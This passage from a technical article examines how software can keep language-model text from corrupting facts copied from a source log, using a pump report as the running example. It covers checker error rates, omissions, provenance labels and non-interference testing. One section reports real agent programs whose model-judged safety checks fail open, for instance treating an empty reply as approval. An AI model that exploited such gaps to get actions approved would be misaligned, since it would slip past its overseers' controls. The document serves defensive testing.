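Accuracy varied widely between sets of claims, from 60.0% to 90.6% for GauntletScore. One set has 558 summaries of news articles, 57 of them faulty. The faulty summaries tend to have a single wrong detail, such as a time or quantity, much like a pump report with one invented event. GauntletScore rejected 33 of the 57, and its first model alone rejected 21. FactCG, a checker from 2025, scored 70.1% on this set, higher than any of the six systems with the best overall averages in 2026 except GauntletScore.

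Other tests give different impressions. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on factual consistency about 91% of the time. This figure is ordinary accuracy, not balanced accuracy, and the task was different. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added more and more factual errors to correct answers and measured the correlation between the errors and each checker's score. A trained entailment model, working on sentences that a language model had split up, reached −0.82, where −1 would be perfect. A prompted judge reached −0.63, but it used a smaller language model, so size may explain part of the gap.

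A trained checker, like any model judge, can also share the writer's errors, and adding simple code to it doesn't always help. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. The rule caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. In running text, a program first has to work out which number a claim refers to, whereas the pump log has every pressure in a labelled field.

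### Block, mark or repair

These error rates matter a great deal when most statements are true. Suppose the pump system writes 1,000 statements, of which 20 are unsupported, and a checker performs as it did on the benchmark. (A log is simpler than most of the benchmark's documents, so the real rates should be better.)

| | GauntletScore | Its first model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements flagged | 15 | 13 |
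| Unsupported statements missed | 5 | 7 |
| Supported statements flagged | 177 | 107 |

With GauntletScore, only about 8% of the flags would be correct. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false alarms waste an expert's time and lead people to ignore the checker. If the software deleted every flagged statement, the report would lose 177 true ones, possibly including the one about the leak at 02:10.

Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the cost of showing an error, $c_e$, and the cost of withholding a true statement, $c_t$. If a share $p$ of the flagged statements is wrong, blocking them pays when

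$$\frac{c_e}{c_t} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Reason for the flag | Share of flags that are right | Blocking pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| The stated arithmetic is wrong (Tesseract) | 91% | 0.1 times a lost true statement |
| The figure isn't on the evidence page (Tesseract) | 45.5% | 1.2 times |
| GauntletScore rejects the statement (example above) | 8% | about 12 times |

A pressure that contradicts its log entry is almost certainly an error, so the software can block it. For the least reliable checks, it usually makes more sense to show the statement with a label such as "not confirmed by the log". This still fails closed, because the reader isn't shown an unconfirmed statement as a sourced fact. A developer can also reserve the verified mark for the clearest cases. When GauntletScore's first two models both confidently accepted a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time,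 but they did so for only a fifth of the claims.

A system can weaken or remove claims that fail a check and still show the rest of the answer. OpenNovelty flags a quotation that fails its check and downgrades the conclusion that relied on it from "can refute" to "cannot refute". Koomullil proposes keeping the largest set of claims that passes every check and logging the rest. Without the log, nobody would notice if the checker kept removing true statements.

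Repair works best for isolated values. If the model writes 7.1 for entry A1, the program can replace it with the correct value, 6.2. But in the sentence "at 7.1 bar, the pump was above its limit of 7 bar", the same replacement would correct the pressure and leave the conclusion wrong. The software should instead withhold the whole sentence, or have the model rewrite it before repeating the check.

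## What an enforced boundary does not cover

The manager who reads the pump report can get a false picture of the night even if every check works and all the times, pressures and quoted remarks match the log exactly. The checks test individual statements, but the manager also draws conclusions from what is missing, how the statements fit together and the commentary around them.

### Facts that the report leaves out

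A summary that reports only entry A3, the restart at 05:15, contains no false statement but leaves out the weeping seal and the stop. A lookup doesn't catch this, because it starts from the report and asks only whether the log supports each statement. To find an omission, a program has to start from the log and ask whether the report includes each entry that the reader needs. If $D$ is the set of entries in the report and $I$ the set of entries that matter, the condition is

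$$I \subseteq D$$

Code can test this only after somebody has defined $I$. The developer could require every entry with a severity of 2 or more, and the summary above would then fail because it omits A1 and A2. But if the operator had rated the leak's severity as 1, a summary could leave it out and still pass. A simpler safeguard is to print "1 of 3 entries shown" with a link to the others.

Omissions are common in ordinary AI summaries of the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 14% of all answers, and 23% of Copilot's, had a significant problem with context, meaning that a non-expert would lack information or perspectives needed to understand the answer. The rate could be different in a system that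 copies its facts, because these were free consumer versions from mid-2025 and 20% of the answers also had significant problems with accuracy.

### Exact quotations that mislead

A slightly fuller pump report might quote "seal weeping" at 02:10 and "restarted" at 05:15. Both quotations are exact, but a reader would probably assume that the pump stopped when the leak began and was out of service for 185 minutes. Entry A2, which the report omits, shows that the pump was stopped for 95 minutes.

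In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) measured how often such problems occur in extractive summaries, which are made entirely of sentences or fragments copied from a document. Human annotators examined 1,600 summaries that 16 systems produced from 100 news articles. They found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of the summaries. The examples in the table use invented remarks by the pump's operator.

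| Problem | Share of summaries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "it" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | "It held after tightening", about a coupling, follows a remark about the seal |
| Such a word has no clear reference | 15.4% | "It held after tightening" appears alone |
| A linking word or fragment connects to the wrong text | 1.1% | "So I stopped the pump" follows an unrelated remark |
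| A linking word or fragment lacks the text it needs | 10.7% | "But it got worse" appears alone |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% | The report has the restart but not the leak |

Only the first and third problems put claims in a summary that the source doesn't support, and together they affect at most 5% of summaries. The second and fourth mostly leave readers uncertain. The 30.3% therefore doesn't show how often readers would form a false belief, which the study didn't measure.

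One article in the study reported that more than 200 climbers had died attempting Mount Everest and that an Indian army team planned to remove rubbish from the mountain. A summary put the fragment about the deaths directly before "to clean up the trash", so it read as if the climbers had died while cleaning.

Of the 16 systems that Zhang, Wan and Bansal compared, the one with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article. The two with the most problems chose the sentences or fragments that best matched a summary written by a person. Consecutive sentences keep words like "it" and "but" next to the text they depend on, which is a good reason to quote whole paragraphs, as Invetech prefers. All 16 systems date from 2022 or earlier, and current language models may select better. Automatic checks may not catch the remaining problems, since four of the five existing measures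 the study tried had little or no correlation with the human labels.

A system can also repeat someone's opinion as fact without naming the speaker. In the broadcasters' study, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", which came from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. The journalists found significant problems of this kind in 6% of answers, which either didn't separate opinion from fact or credited an opinion to the wrong person. The rate ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters. The overall rate may understate the problem for contested subjects, because some questions, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, left little room for opinion. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication with similar results.

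Software can prevent part of this by storing the speaker with the quotation and always printing both, as in "operator's grade: 2".

### An exact copy of a wrong source

If the gauge was stuck when it recorded 6.2 at 02:10, the program copies that false reading into the report. If the search returns the log for pump 8 by mistake, the values in the report match the log exactly but describe the wrong pump.

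The second error is easier to prevent because each entry can include its pump number and date, and the program can reject any entry that doesn't match the request. A program can compare the gauge reading with a second instrument or a plausible range, but a stuck gauge often shows a plausible value.

In the broadcasters' study, one Gemini answer about Elon Musk combined several such errors. It cited a Radio France segment, misquoted it and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. Software could have caught the altered quotation by comparing it with the transcript, and the wrong link by comparing the web address with the named broadcaster. But the segment was satire, so even with both errors corrected, Gemini would still have offered a comedian's joke as evidence on a serious question. To prevent that, someone who knows the programme would have to label it as satire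 in the collection.

### Facts that leak into the commentary

The commentary is usually the least protected part of a report. ARGUS acknowledges that its model-written prose may contain errors, and Proof-Carrying Numbers still displays a number it can't verify, but without the verification mark. The model can therefore misstate a fact a few lines below the correct value.

Developers can restrict the commentary, but each restriction leaves other ways to state a fact.

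| Commentary on pump 3 | Rule that would catch it |
|---|---|
| "The seal leaked at 7.1 bar" | No digits outside placeholders |
| "The seal leaked at seven bar" | No number words |
| "The pressure climbed after the restart" | Words for trends must match a calculation |
| "The new seal held until morning" | No simple rule |

The pressure fell from 6.2 to 5.1 bar, so the third sentence is false although it contains no number. A program could compute the direction and supply the word "fell", much as the machining script checks statements about trends. The last sentence describes an invented event in ordinary words, and only a check on meaning or a restriction on nearly every word would stop it. The rules also block harmless text. A ban on number words would reject "one possible cause is wear".

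### A guarantee of no hallucination

*Al-Ghasali* (Abdelwahab, 2026) restricts nearly every word of the language model's output and claims to prove "the absolute absence" of certain hallucinations. The system answers questions of Islamic law, such as whether a *tayammum* (a dry ablution with dust) is valid. The user enters yes-or-no conditions, a finite state automaton (a program that moves between a fixed set of states by fixed rules) determines the ruling, and a language model writes an explanation. For each session, the software builds a grammar from the recorded conditions and rulings and masks every token that the grammar doesn't allow.

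Let $J$ be the set of legal facts in the session, which are the rulings, the conditions and the causes or obstacles behind them. The main claim about the text $T$ is then

$$\text{for every legal fact } \varphi \text{ asserted in } T,\quad \varphi \in J$$

The theorem covers only legal facts that the text contains. It doesn't require the text to include every important member of $J$, so an explanation could omit a condition without violating the theorem. The definitions also exclude connecting phrases and interpretive text, which the paper calls "Linguistic Artifacts". Its examples include historical quotations that are absent from the session, so a made-up quotation from a medieval jurist wouldn't count as a hallucination if it asserted no legal fact.

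The first half of the theorem is that the text can't contain a ruling different from the automaton's. But the proof shows only that the model can't change the automaton's stored verdict, "even if the LLM generates text asserting a false ruling". The equivalent in the pump system would be proving that the database still has 6.2 when the report gives 7.1. The gap looks repairable, because the mask allows only the actual ruling in the place reserved for it.

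The second half concerns the other legal facts. It relies on the mask, so it works only if the model can't state a legal fact in the unmasked text between the masked terms. The paper describes a related danger, in which the model writes that the ablution is valid and then adds that everybody rejects this view. It therefore limits the connecting words to a neutral list that includes "is", "and" and "because of" and excludes words such as "however" and "not".

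This restriction is much stronger than a ban on digits, but "because of" is neutral only when a rule has already established the cause. The automaton's rules establish the cause for the ablution. The pump log has no field for causes, but a model could still combine the log's remarks with words from the neutral list to write "stopped by operator because of seal weeping", which states a cause the log does not record.

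The theorem also assumes that the legal concepts form a fixed, finite list. It does not guarantee that the rule tables are right or that the user's input is true. If the user wrongly reports that there is no water, the system rules on a false premise, and the theorem still holds.

In the paper's worked example, the grammar allows only one phrase at each point, so the model can only output that the ablution is valid because water is absent and dust is present. The mask gives each permitted phrase a probability of 1, regardless of the probability the model originally assigned it, so an ordinary template would print the same sentence. The example is safe because the grammar leaves no alternatives. A grammar with more options would allow explanations that sound more natural, but it would also allow more ways to combine true facts into a false sentence.

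Abdelwahab describes sending the session history to the model GLM-4.6 as a prompt over a web interface. The proof applies to this setup only if the interface also enforces the grammar.

### Trust in the text beside the facts

A reader who sees a verified mark beside "6.2 bar" may also believe the sentence below it. Experiments on citations show that people often respond to the presence of evidence without examining it.

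In an experiment with 4,927 participants, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of US adults. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was just as large when the links included broken, invalid or invented ones.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people typed their own questions into a website and rated the answers. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, although citations taken at random from other people's questions raised trust less than relevant ones. They checked the citations in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Checking only meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address, so participants may have read the sources even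 less often.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied people whose task was to find errors. The 162 participants judged facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles. The researchers had made about 30% of these facts wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three retrieved passages, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The last two columns are not in the paper but are estimates calculated from its figures for acceptance and overall accuracy.

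| Supporting material | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | 41% | 98% |

Participants who saw the explanations worked faster but missed more than half of the errors. The explanations also increased trust in the system that had extracted the answers, which was 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among participants who saw the full article and 4.3 among those who saw the passages. Participants didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the articles or passages.

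It is plausible that a manager who trusts a verified value in the pump report would therefore trust the commentary too, but none of these three experiments tested that. The broadcasters had a similar worry. ChatGPT ended one answer, drawn almost entirely from Radio France, with an uncited conclusion that called the figures behind US tariffs "exaggerated". A reader could easily take this for Radio France's own view. If the pump report ended with "a quiet night overall" under three quotations from the log, the manager might likewise attribute that judgement to the operator.

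Labelling the commentary as unverified may not stop readers from trusting it. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), readers of advisory texts rated their trust at 3.94 out of 5 on average and generally found the texts credible in every disclaimer condition. Marking only the doubtful statements can also make the unmarked ones seem more accurate than they are, which *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes as the "implied truth effect". The pump report should therefore label both the checked statements and the commentary, for example "matches entry A1" and "model's interpretation, not checked".

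Even an accurate mark can become misleading later. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials, found that students treated a "verified" label as a substitute for checking, and warns that the label can stay in place after the checking behind it has become cursory. It recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. For the pump report, the software could store the rule and the log version used for each mark.

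### Interpretations that return as facts

Many systems save their reports and search them to answer later questions. Suppose Monday's report contains "the seal is failing", and the software files it with the logs. When an engineer asks about the seal on Tuesday, the model quotes that sentence and cites the file. The quotation check passes because the words are now in the record.

The same mistake can make the engineers' rule about two mentions of weeping fail. If the saved report repeats "seal weeping" and the program counts the repetition as another entry, the rule produces "the seal is failing" from a single observation.

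One remedy is to store evidence and conclusions separately. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system for AI agents with four stores:

- facts about the world
- the agent's own experiences and actions
- neutral summaries of people and things, compiled from the first two stores
- the agent's opinions, with confidence scores and dates

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), software can query this system's facts and opinions about a subject separately. But the component that forms new opinions reads the old opinions and the summaries before the raw facts, then saves its conclusions as further opinions. An opinion saved on Monday that "the seal is failing" could therefore influence Tuesday's opinion before the system has read Tuesday's log. The summaries can also contain interpretation. "Pump 3 has a recurring seal problem" sounds like a neutral profile, but it is an interpretation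 under the definitions used here.

*Belief Memory* (2026) keeps references to the evidence with each conclusion, along with a score for how strongly the evidence supports it. When new evidence agrees with an existing conclusion, the system combines the scores with a rule called noisy-OR. In its usual form, a score $p$ and new evidence of strength $\Delta$ give

$$p' = 1-(1-p)(1-\Delta)$$

If the 02:10 entry supports "the seal is failing" with a strength of 0.5, and the system later treats its own summary of that entry as new evidence of the same strength, the score rises to 0.75 although nobody has looked at the pump again. The software can prevent this by using the references to trace both items to A1 and counting them once. *Belief Memory* cautions that its scores are for ranking and updating and are not calibrated probabilities, so 0.75 wouldn't mean a 75% chance that the seal is failing.

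Separate stores also need *write permissions*, which determine who or what may add to each one. In the pump system, only the program that imports the operator's log should be able to write to the source record. The model can save its conclusions in another store, which the fact checker never searches. This makes the boundary capability-bound, whereas an instruction to save opinions in the right place would only make it a requested one.

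Provenance labels are necessary once the software combines material from several stores. As *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) puts it, an agent should treat a first-hand observation differently from a claim by an untrusted agent. That requires the label to survive every later step. Let $\ell(x)$ be 0 if $x$ comes only from the source record and 1 if a model had any influence on it. When a program $g$ computes a value from several inputs, the result takes the highest label among them:

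$$\ell(g(x_1,\ldots,x_n)) = \max(\ell(x_1),\ldots,\ell(x_n))$$

Computer security has long used this idea under the name *information-flow tracking*. The 95-minute stop is labeled 0 because both times come from the log. If the model had estimated either time, the duration would be labeled 1, even though a program did the subtraction correctly.

The label has to cover choices as well as values. Suppose a program adds up the durations of all the stops that the model classified as seal faults. The durations come from the log, but the model decided which ones to include, so the total needs label 1. Any text a model writes also needs label 1, because any token in the context window could have influenced it.

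As a result, almost all prose gets the label 1, which makes the label of little use. Placeholders help because the program fetches each value from the source record again. In "the seal is probably failing, since the pressure was 6.2 bar", the sentence has the label 1 and the 6.2 has the label 0. The software should keep these labels in a database, because a later summary could drop a label that is only a phrase in the text, such as "in my interpretation", just as compaction dropped most of the users' rules in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

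### What is left for a person to check

Developers who favour enforced boundaries can accept these limits and still argue that a narrow guarantee reduces the work of review. Suppose a monthly report has 200 copied values and 15 sentences of commentary. At the 33 seconds per item that participants needed with retrieved passages, checking all 215 items would take almost two hours. If software guarantees that the values match the log, a reviewer can spend three minutes on each sentence of commentary and finish in 45 minutes.

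The experiment by Irons and colleagues gives this argument some support. Showing people the relevant passages instead of the whole article cut the time they took by 28%, with no significant loss of accuracy overall. For short answers, such as the location of a study, the type of supporting material made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people did best with the full article, although its advantage over the passages wasn't statistically significant. A reviewer should therefore have the whole log when judging "the seal is failing", even if a single entry is enough to confirm a reading of 6.2 bar.

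The saving is worthwhile only if the reviewer checks the commentary. The participants who looked at one citation in ten were not required to check anything. The reviewer also needs a list of the entries that the report left out, because an omitted leak appears in neither the 200 values nor the 15 sentences.

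## How to test whether the boundary holds

A test of the boundary has to vary what the model returns, because a pump report can match the log even when the boundary is broken, if the model happened to be right that night. Suppose a bug makes the software copy the severity of entry A1 from the model's reply instead of from the log. If the logged severity is 2, the report will be wrong only when the model returns something else.

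### The property to test

Call a part of the report a *fact field* if the software presents it as coming from the source record, as it does with the 02:10 pressure. Let $S$ be the source record, $m$ everything the model returns while the software builds the report, and $F(S,m)$ the resulting fact fields. For a fixed source record, the fact fields must be the same whatever the model returns:

$$F(S,m) = F(S,m') \quad \text{for all } m, m'$$

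This is a form of *non-interference*, a concept from computer security. One part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can change what the other observes. Goguen and Meseguer introduced the idea in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), and it became a foundation for military systems that handle several levels of secrecy. *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, defines it for two groups of users. Group $G$ does not interfere with group $G'$ if, after any sequence of commands, the users in $G'$ observe what they would have observed without $G$'s commands.

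In a military system, $G$ might be the users with access to secrets and $G'$ the users without it. In the pump system, $G$ is the model and $G'$ is the reader of the fact fields. The military rule prevents secrets from leaking, while the pump rule keeps unreliable text out of the fact fields.

Non-interference alone isn't enough. A program that printed "6.2 bar" for every entry would satisfy it perfectly. Each fact field also has to match the log, so the full requirement for field $f$ of entry $e$ is

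$$F_{e,f}(S,m) = R(e,f) \quad \text{for all } m$$

Some designs can meet only the weaker condition that every fact field in the report either equals $R(e,f)$ or is marked as withheld. If a program rejects drafts that contain a wrong pressure, the model can't change the pressure in the report, but it can cause the software to withhold it. If the model chooses which entries to mention, it can leave out the leak and still meet this condition, so a developer who wants to prevent that needs a separate test of which entries appear.

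### Replacing the model with a stub

To test an enforced boundary, the developer replaces the model with a *stub*, a small program that returns bad replies the developer has prepared. The example in the table is a pump report in which a program copies the times, pressures, remarks and grades, while the model classifies events and writes a commentary.

| What the stub returns | Required result |
|---|---|
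| Pressure 7.1 and severity 4 for A1 | The report has 6.2 bar and severity 2, and the software logs both differences |
| The answers for A1 and A3 swapped | Every time, pressure, remark and grade stays with its own entry, though the event types are wrong |
| A pressure of 5.4 for A2 | "No pressure recorded in A2" |
| An invented entry A4, "seal replaced" | No A4 among the facts |
| A real entry from the log for pump 8 | The software rejects the entry |
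| No answer for A1 | A1 still appears, with the type "not classified" |
| An empty reply, a refusal or broken JSON | All the copied facts appear, with a notice that there is no commentary |
| A commentary with "7.1 bar, matches entry A1" | The software deletes the imitation of its own mark or withholds the sentence |
| "Seal replaced" as a quotation from A1 | The software removes the quotation marks and the citation, or withholds the sentence |
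| "The new seal held until morning" | The sentence appears only in the commentary, labelled "model's interpretation, not checked" |

One wrong fact field is enough to show that the boundary has failed, without any statistics. A pass applies whichever model the system uses, because the code treats a given reply the same way whichever model produced it. But a pass covers only the replies that the stub returned. To show that the boundary holds for every possible reply, the developer has to reason from the code. This is possible with Microsoft's merge rule for shift logs, because the line that fills the deterministic fields doesn't use the model's answer.

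The table's last row also shows the limit of the method. The sentence about the new seal is false, but the software still passes the test because it labels the sentence correctly.

### Bad replies that real programs accepted

Weng and colleagues tested agent programs in a similar way. For each of 60 suspected weaknesses, they passed a bad value to the program's real downstream code without calling a model. They counted a defence only if it was active by default and stopped a variant of the bad value as well.

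Enforcing the missing rule in code stopped all 38 failures that were later triggered. But it stopped a variant of the bad value in only 35 cases, and it closed off all variants and related routes in only 23. After fixing a bug, a developer should therefore rerun the test with the stub returning several variations of the reply that exposed the bug. Testing only with a real model would have missed the 22 weaknesses that were never triggered.

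Several of these programs failed on replies that a tester might not think to try. STORM, which writes articles, asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." to whether a topic is acceptable. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it accepts the topic when the model replies with a lowercase "no" or a polite refusal. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional check in which a model judges whether an action complies with a security policy. The check treats an empty reply, a malformed reply or a failed request as approval.

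When JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, had no tools to offer the model for a task, the model named one anyway in all five runs. The program accepted these names because they happened to exist in the full catalogue. The stub for the pump report should therefore return a real entry from another pump's log as well as an obviously fictional entry, A4.

The research assistant gpt-researcher removed dangerous code from replies in two of its displays but not in a third. The pump report could have the same problem if the software shows it on a web page, emails it and exports it as a PDF. The developer should run every stub reply through each of these outputs.

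### Generating bad replies at random

A program can also generate bad replies that nobody has thought of. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) describes random testing of a simple machine that tracks the flow of information. The tests found violations of non-interference, and a further step reduced each one to an example simple enough for a person to understand.

For the pump report, the program would generate two random replies for the same log, build a report from each and compare the fact fields. Most replies should be well formed with a few wrong values, because the software would reject completely random text before the merge. Suppose a reply with 40 altered values changes the fact fields. The program would undo the alterations one at a time, leaving each undone if the fields still differ, and might end with only a wrong severity for A1.

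The paper recommends random testing even to developers who want a full proof. Random tests find the obvious mistakes quickly, so developers can start the proof once the design is correct or nearly so.

### Changing the source

A stub can't test a requested boundary, because that boundary depends entirely on the model following the instruction. The stub's 7.1 would go straight into the report, so the test would always fail. The tester has to run the real model many times and estimate how often it breaks the rule. Four kinds of probe are useful for this, and two of them change the source record.

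One test is to change a single value in the log, such as the 02:10 pressure from 6.2 to 3.4 bar, and leave the rest alone. The report should then give that pressure as 3.4 bar, and no other fact should change. A model that still reports about 6 bar is relying on something other than the log, such as typical pressures in its training text.

De and Pavuluri measured both halves of this in their study of pain ratings. In some trials they made changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding transcription errors. In others they changed the rating that the volunteer spoke aloud. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the model's answer on the scale from 1 to 10, they calculate

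$$I = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|\Delta|}{9} \text{ over harmless changes}, \qquad S = \text{average of } \frac{|\Delta|}{9} \text{ over changed ratings}$$

and combine them as $2IS/(I+S)$. A model that always gives the same answer has $S=0$ and scores zero overall. All seven models scored between 0.78 and 0.82.

$S$ depends on the size of the change as well as on the model. If the spoken rating goes from 3 to 5, a model that copies it perfectly scores only 2/9, or about 0.22. For the pump report, it is simpler to count how often the output equals the new value and how often any other fact changed.

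Another test is to delete a fact, such as the 05:15 pressure, and ask for it. The correct answer is "not recorded". The tester then restores the pressure and asks again, because a model that always answers "not recorded" would pass the first test. De and Pavuluri included such a control. When the volunteer stated a rating, the models extracted it correctly 94% to 100% of the time, so an inability to read the transcripts doesn't explain why they declined to give a rating on the others. The tester must also remove the fact from everything the model receives. If an earlier summary in the conversation still contains 5.1 bar, the model can report that value without inventing it.

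### Changing the request

The tester can instead leave the log alone and plant a false detail in the request. In some trials, the request includes "the 7.1 bar reading at 02:10", which the log contradicts. In others, it includes "last night's seal replacement", which doesn't appear in the log. The gap between Eliav's low error rates and the high ones in Omar and colleagues' clinical cases suggests that results for one kind of false detail don't predict results for the other.

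Results also depend on the kind of pressure in the request. When De and Pavuluri's prompt required a rating, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave confident pain scores far more often than GPT-4o mini. When the user instead suggested "about an 8 out of 10", GPT-4o mini gave confident scores in 42% of trials and Gemini in 10%. A developer who compared these models under only one kind of pressure could easily choose the worse one for the pump station.

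The remaining test uses the same source but changes the instructions for interpreting it. One request asks for a report for the maintenance contractor, who wants to show that pump 3 ran well. The other asks for a report for the owner, who is preparing a complaint. The interpretations may differ, but any pressure, time or grade that appears in both reports must be the same. The tester should also compare which entries each report includes, because the contractor's report could omit the leak without changing any values.

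Two reports written from the same brief can differ because the model samples its words, so the tester also needs pairs with identical briefs as a baseline. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the facts differ in 4 of 100 pairs with the same brief and in 11 of 100 pairs with opposite briefs. The difference in briefs would then account for about 7 of the 11, and sampling for the rest. If software enforces the boundary, the factual values shouldn't differ in any pair.

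### Documents written for the test

A correct answer doesn't show that the model read the source if it could have got the answer elsewhere. With a well-known public document, the model may have learned the facts in training. Testers can rule this out by generating a fictional corpus.

Roig's fictional leases and reports come from a method called RIKER, short for Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating. RIKER creates the facts before the documents and draws names from shared lists, so the agent who closes a lease can also appear in a field report and a staff evaluation. This allows questions about totals and comparisons across documents. For questions about people who aren't in the documents, RIKER uses leftover names from the same lists, which look as plausible as the names in the documents.

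A program scores the answers against the original facts, so the same answer always gets the same score. The method also needs no language model to write the documents. Roig cites earlier research in which smaller models did better on text they had generated themselves, and this method avoids that bias.

A new random seed produces a corpus that has the same structure but that no model can have seen. To check whether the results depended on the particular corpus, Roig ran four models on four corpora of 128,000 tokens each. Overall accuracy varied by 1.5 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM 4.5, 2.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 6.1 for the much weaker Granite-4-Small. The ranking of the models stayed essentially the same.

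A test of the pump system could borrow two features of Eliav's fictional world. Many of its entities share details, such as a discoverer, which makes them easy to mix up. The scored facts are also hard to guess, with odds of about 1 in 1,000 for a person's name. A fictional pumping station could likewise have dozens of similar pumps, each with pressures that a model would be unlikely to guess.

The test documents should also have the same layout as the real system's documents. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered 38.3% of Eliav's recall questions correctly from plain text and between 82% and 87% from the same facts in a table, in prose or with Markdown headings. But for Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens, plain text was the best of the four layouts.

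Roig describes success on synthetic documents as necessary but not sufficient. A system that can't extract known facts from tidy templates will fail on real documents, but success on templates doesn't show that it can handle an operator's typing errors and private abbreviations. A test of the pump system therefore also needs some real logs, with answers that people have checked.

### What a clean run proves

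Suppose the real model breaks the rule with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above $p_{\max}$, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

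| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% (just under) |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

The developer would need about 15,000 trials with no failures to support the target in the last row, which is about 0.02% per gap for the monthly report with 50 missing readings. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

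By contrast, the stub needs only one run per case if the software is deterministic, because the same reply always produces the same report.

### Repeated questions and single wordings

The formula requires independent trials, and asking one question ten times doesn't provide ten of them. If the missing 03:40 pressure is easy to detect, a model will probably decline all ten times, which shows little about how it would handle a gap in a longer or messier log. With 30 questions asked ten times each, the bound is 1% if all 300 answers are independent and 9.5% if every repetition gives the same result. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, and the cautious choice is to count only the 30 questions.

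Eliav's study recorded 5,760 answers without a fabrication. If those answers were independent, the upper bound on the fabrication rate would be about 0.05%. But they come from at most 120 distinct questions, which the study put to up to five models in four layouts, three times each. With $n=120$, the bound is 2.5%. Three of the models could handle only the four shorter document lengths, so each received at most 80 distinct questions and has a bound of 3.7%.

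Roig's results show how much the choice of questions can affect the measured fabrication rate. He wrote four sets of 150 questions about facts missing from the same documents and asked each question eight times. Qwen3-235B's fabrication rate ranged from 11.2% on one set to 18.5% on another, a spread of 7.3 points. Chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 2 points if all 1,200 answers to each set were independent, or about 6 if only the 150 questions were. Other models varied less, and Granite-4-Small's rate stayed within a 0.7-point range.

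The same applies to trials that share a source. De and Pavuluri treat the 51 volunteers as the independent units instead of their thousands of recordings, because recordings of one person tend to be alike. If a test is meant to measure how the pump system performs across different nights, a hundred questions about one night's log are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

Tests also need several wordings, since whether GPT-5.2 declined in the pain study depended heavily on how the demand was phrased. Suppose one in five ways of phrasing a request causes a model to invent a pressure. A test with a single wording would miss the problem 80% of the time, even if it repeated that wording 300 times. A test with five independent wordings would still miss it 33% of the time ($0.8^5$), and it takes 14 to bring this below 5%.

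### Wrong facts shown and true facts withheld

A system that withheld every statement would pass all the tests for invented facts, so the results need a second number. Suppose a test set has 100 wrong statements and 900 true ones. (The results in the table are made up.)

| System | Wrong statements shown as facts | True statements withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| Withholds everything | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 |
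| Strict comparison of characters | 2 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
| Comparison after normalising the text | 2 of 100 | 20 of 900 |

The last two systems let through the same number of errors, and only the right-hand column shows that one is far more useful. To fill in that column for an enforced boundary, the developer can use a stub that returns correct answers in different forms, such as giving the pressure as "6.2", "6.20" and "6.2 bar", or quoting "seal weeping" with curly quotation marks. The software should accept every form that the developer has decided to allow.

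Combining the two rates into one score requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of error. De and Pavuluri varied the weight given to declining when the transcript did contain an answer, and the ranking of their seven models stayed stable over a wide range of weights. Rankings of other systems may not be as stable, so a developer should report both rates and let readers choose the weights.

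### Correcting a model judge with human labels

A program can score pressures and missing values, but deciding whether "the seal was leaking slowly" is a fair paraphrase takes judgement. Testers often use a language model for this because people are slow and expensive. Roig cites research that documents 12 biases in such judges, including favouring long answers and their own output. A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. The share of statements it flags can therefore differ from the true error rate, but testers can use human labels to correct it.

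In another made-up example, a judge flags 50 of 1,000 statements. People check all 50 and find that 41 are wrong. They also check a random sample of 190 of the other 950 statements and find 8 wrong, which suggests about 40 errors among all 950. The estimated error rate is 81 in 1,000, or 8.1%, although the judge flagged only 5%. Checking only the flagged statements would have revealed the judge's 9 false alarms but none of the errors it missed.

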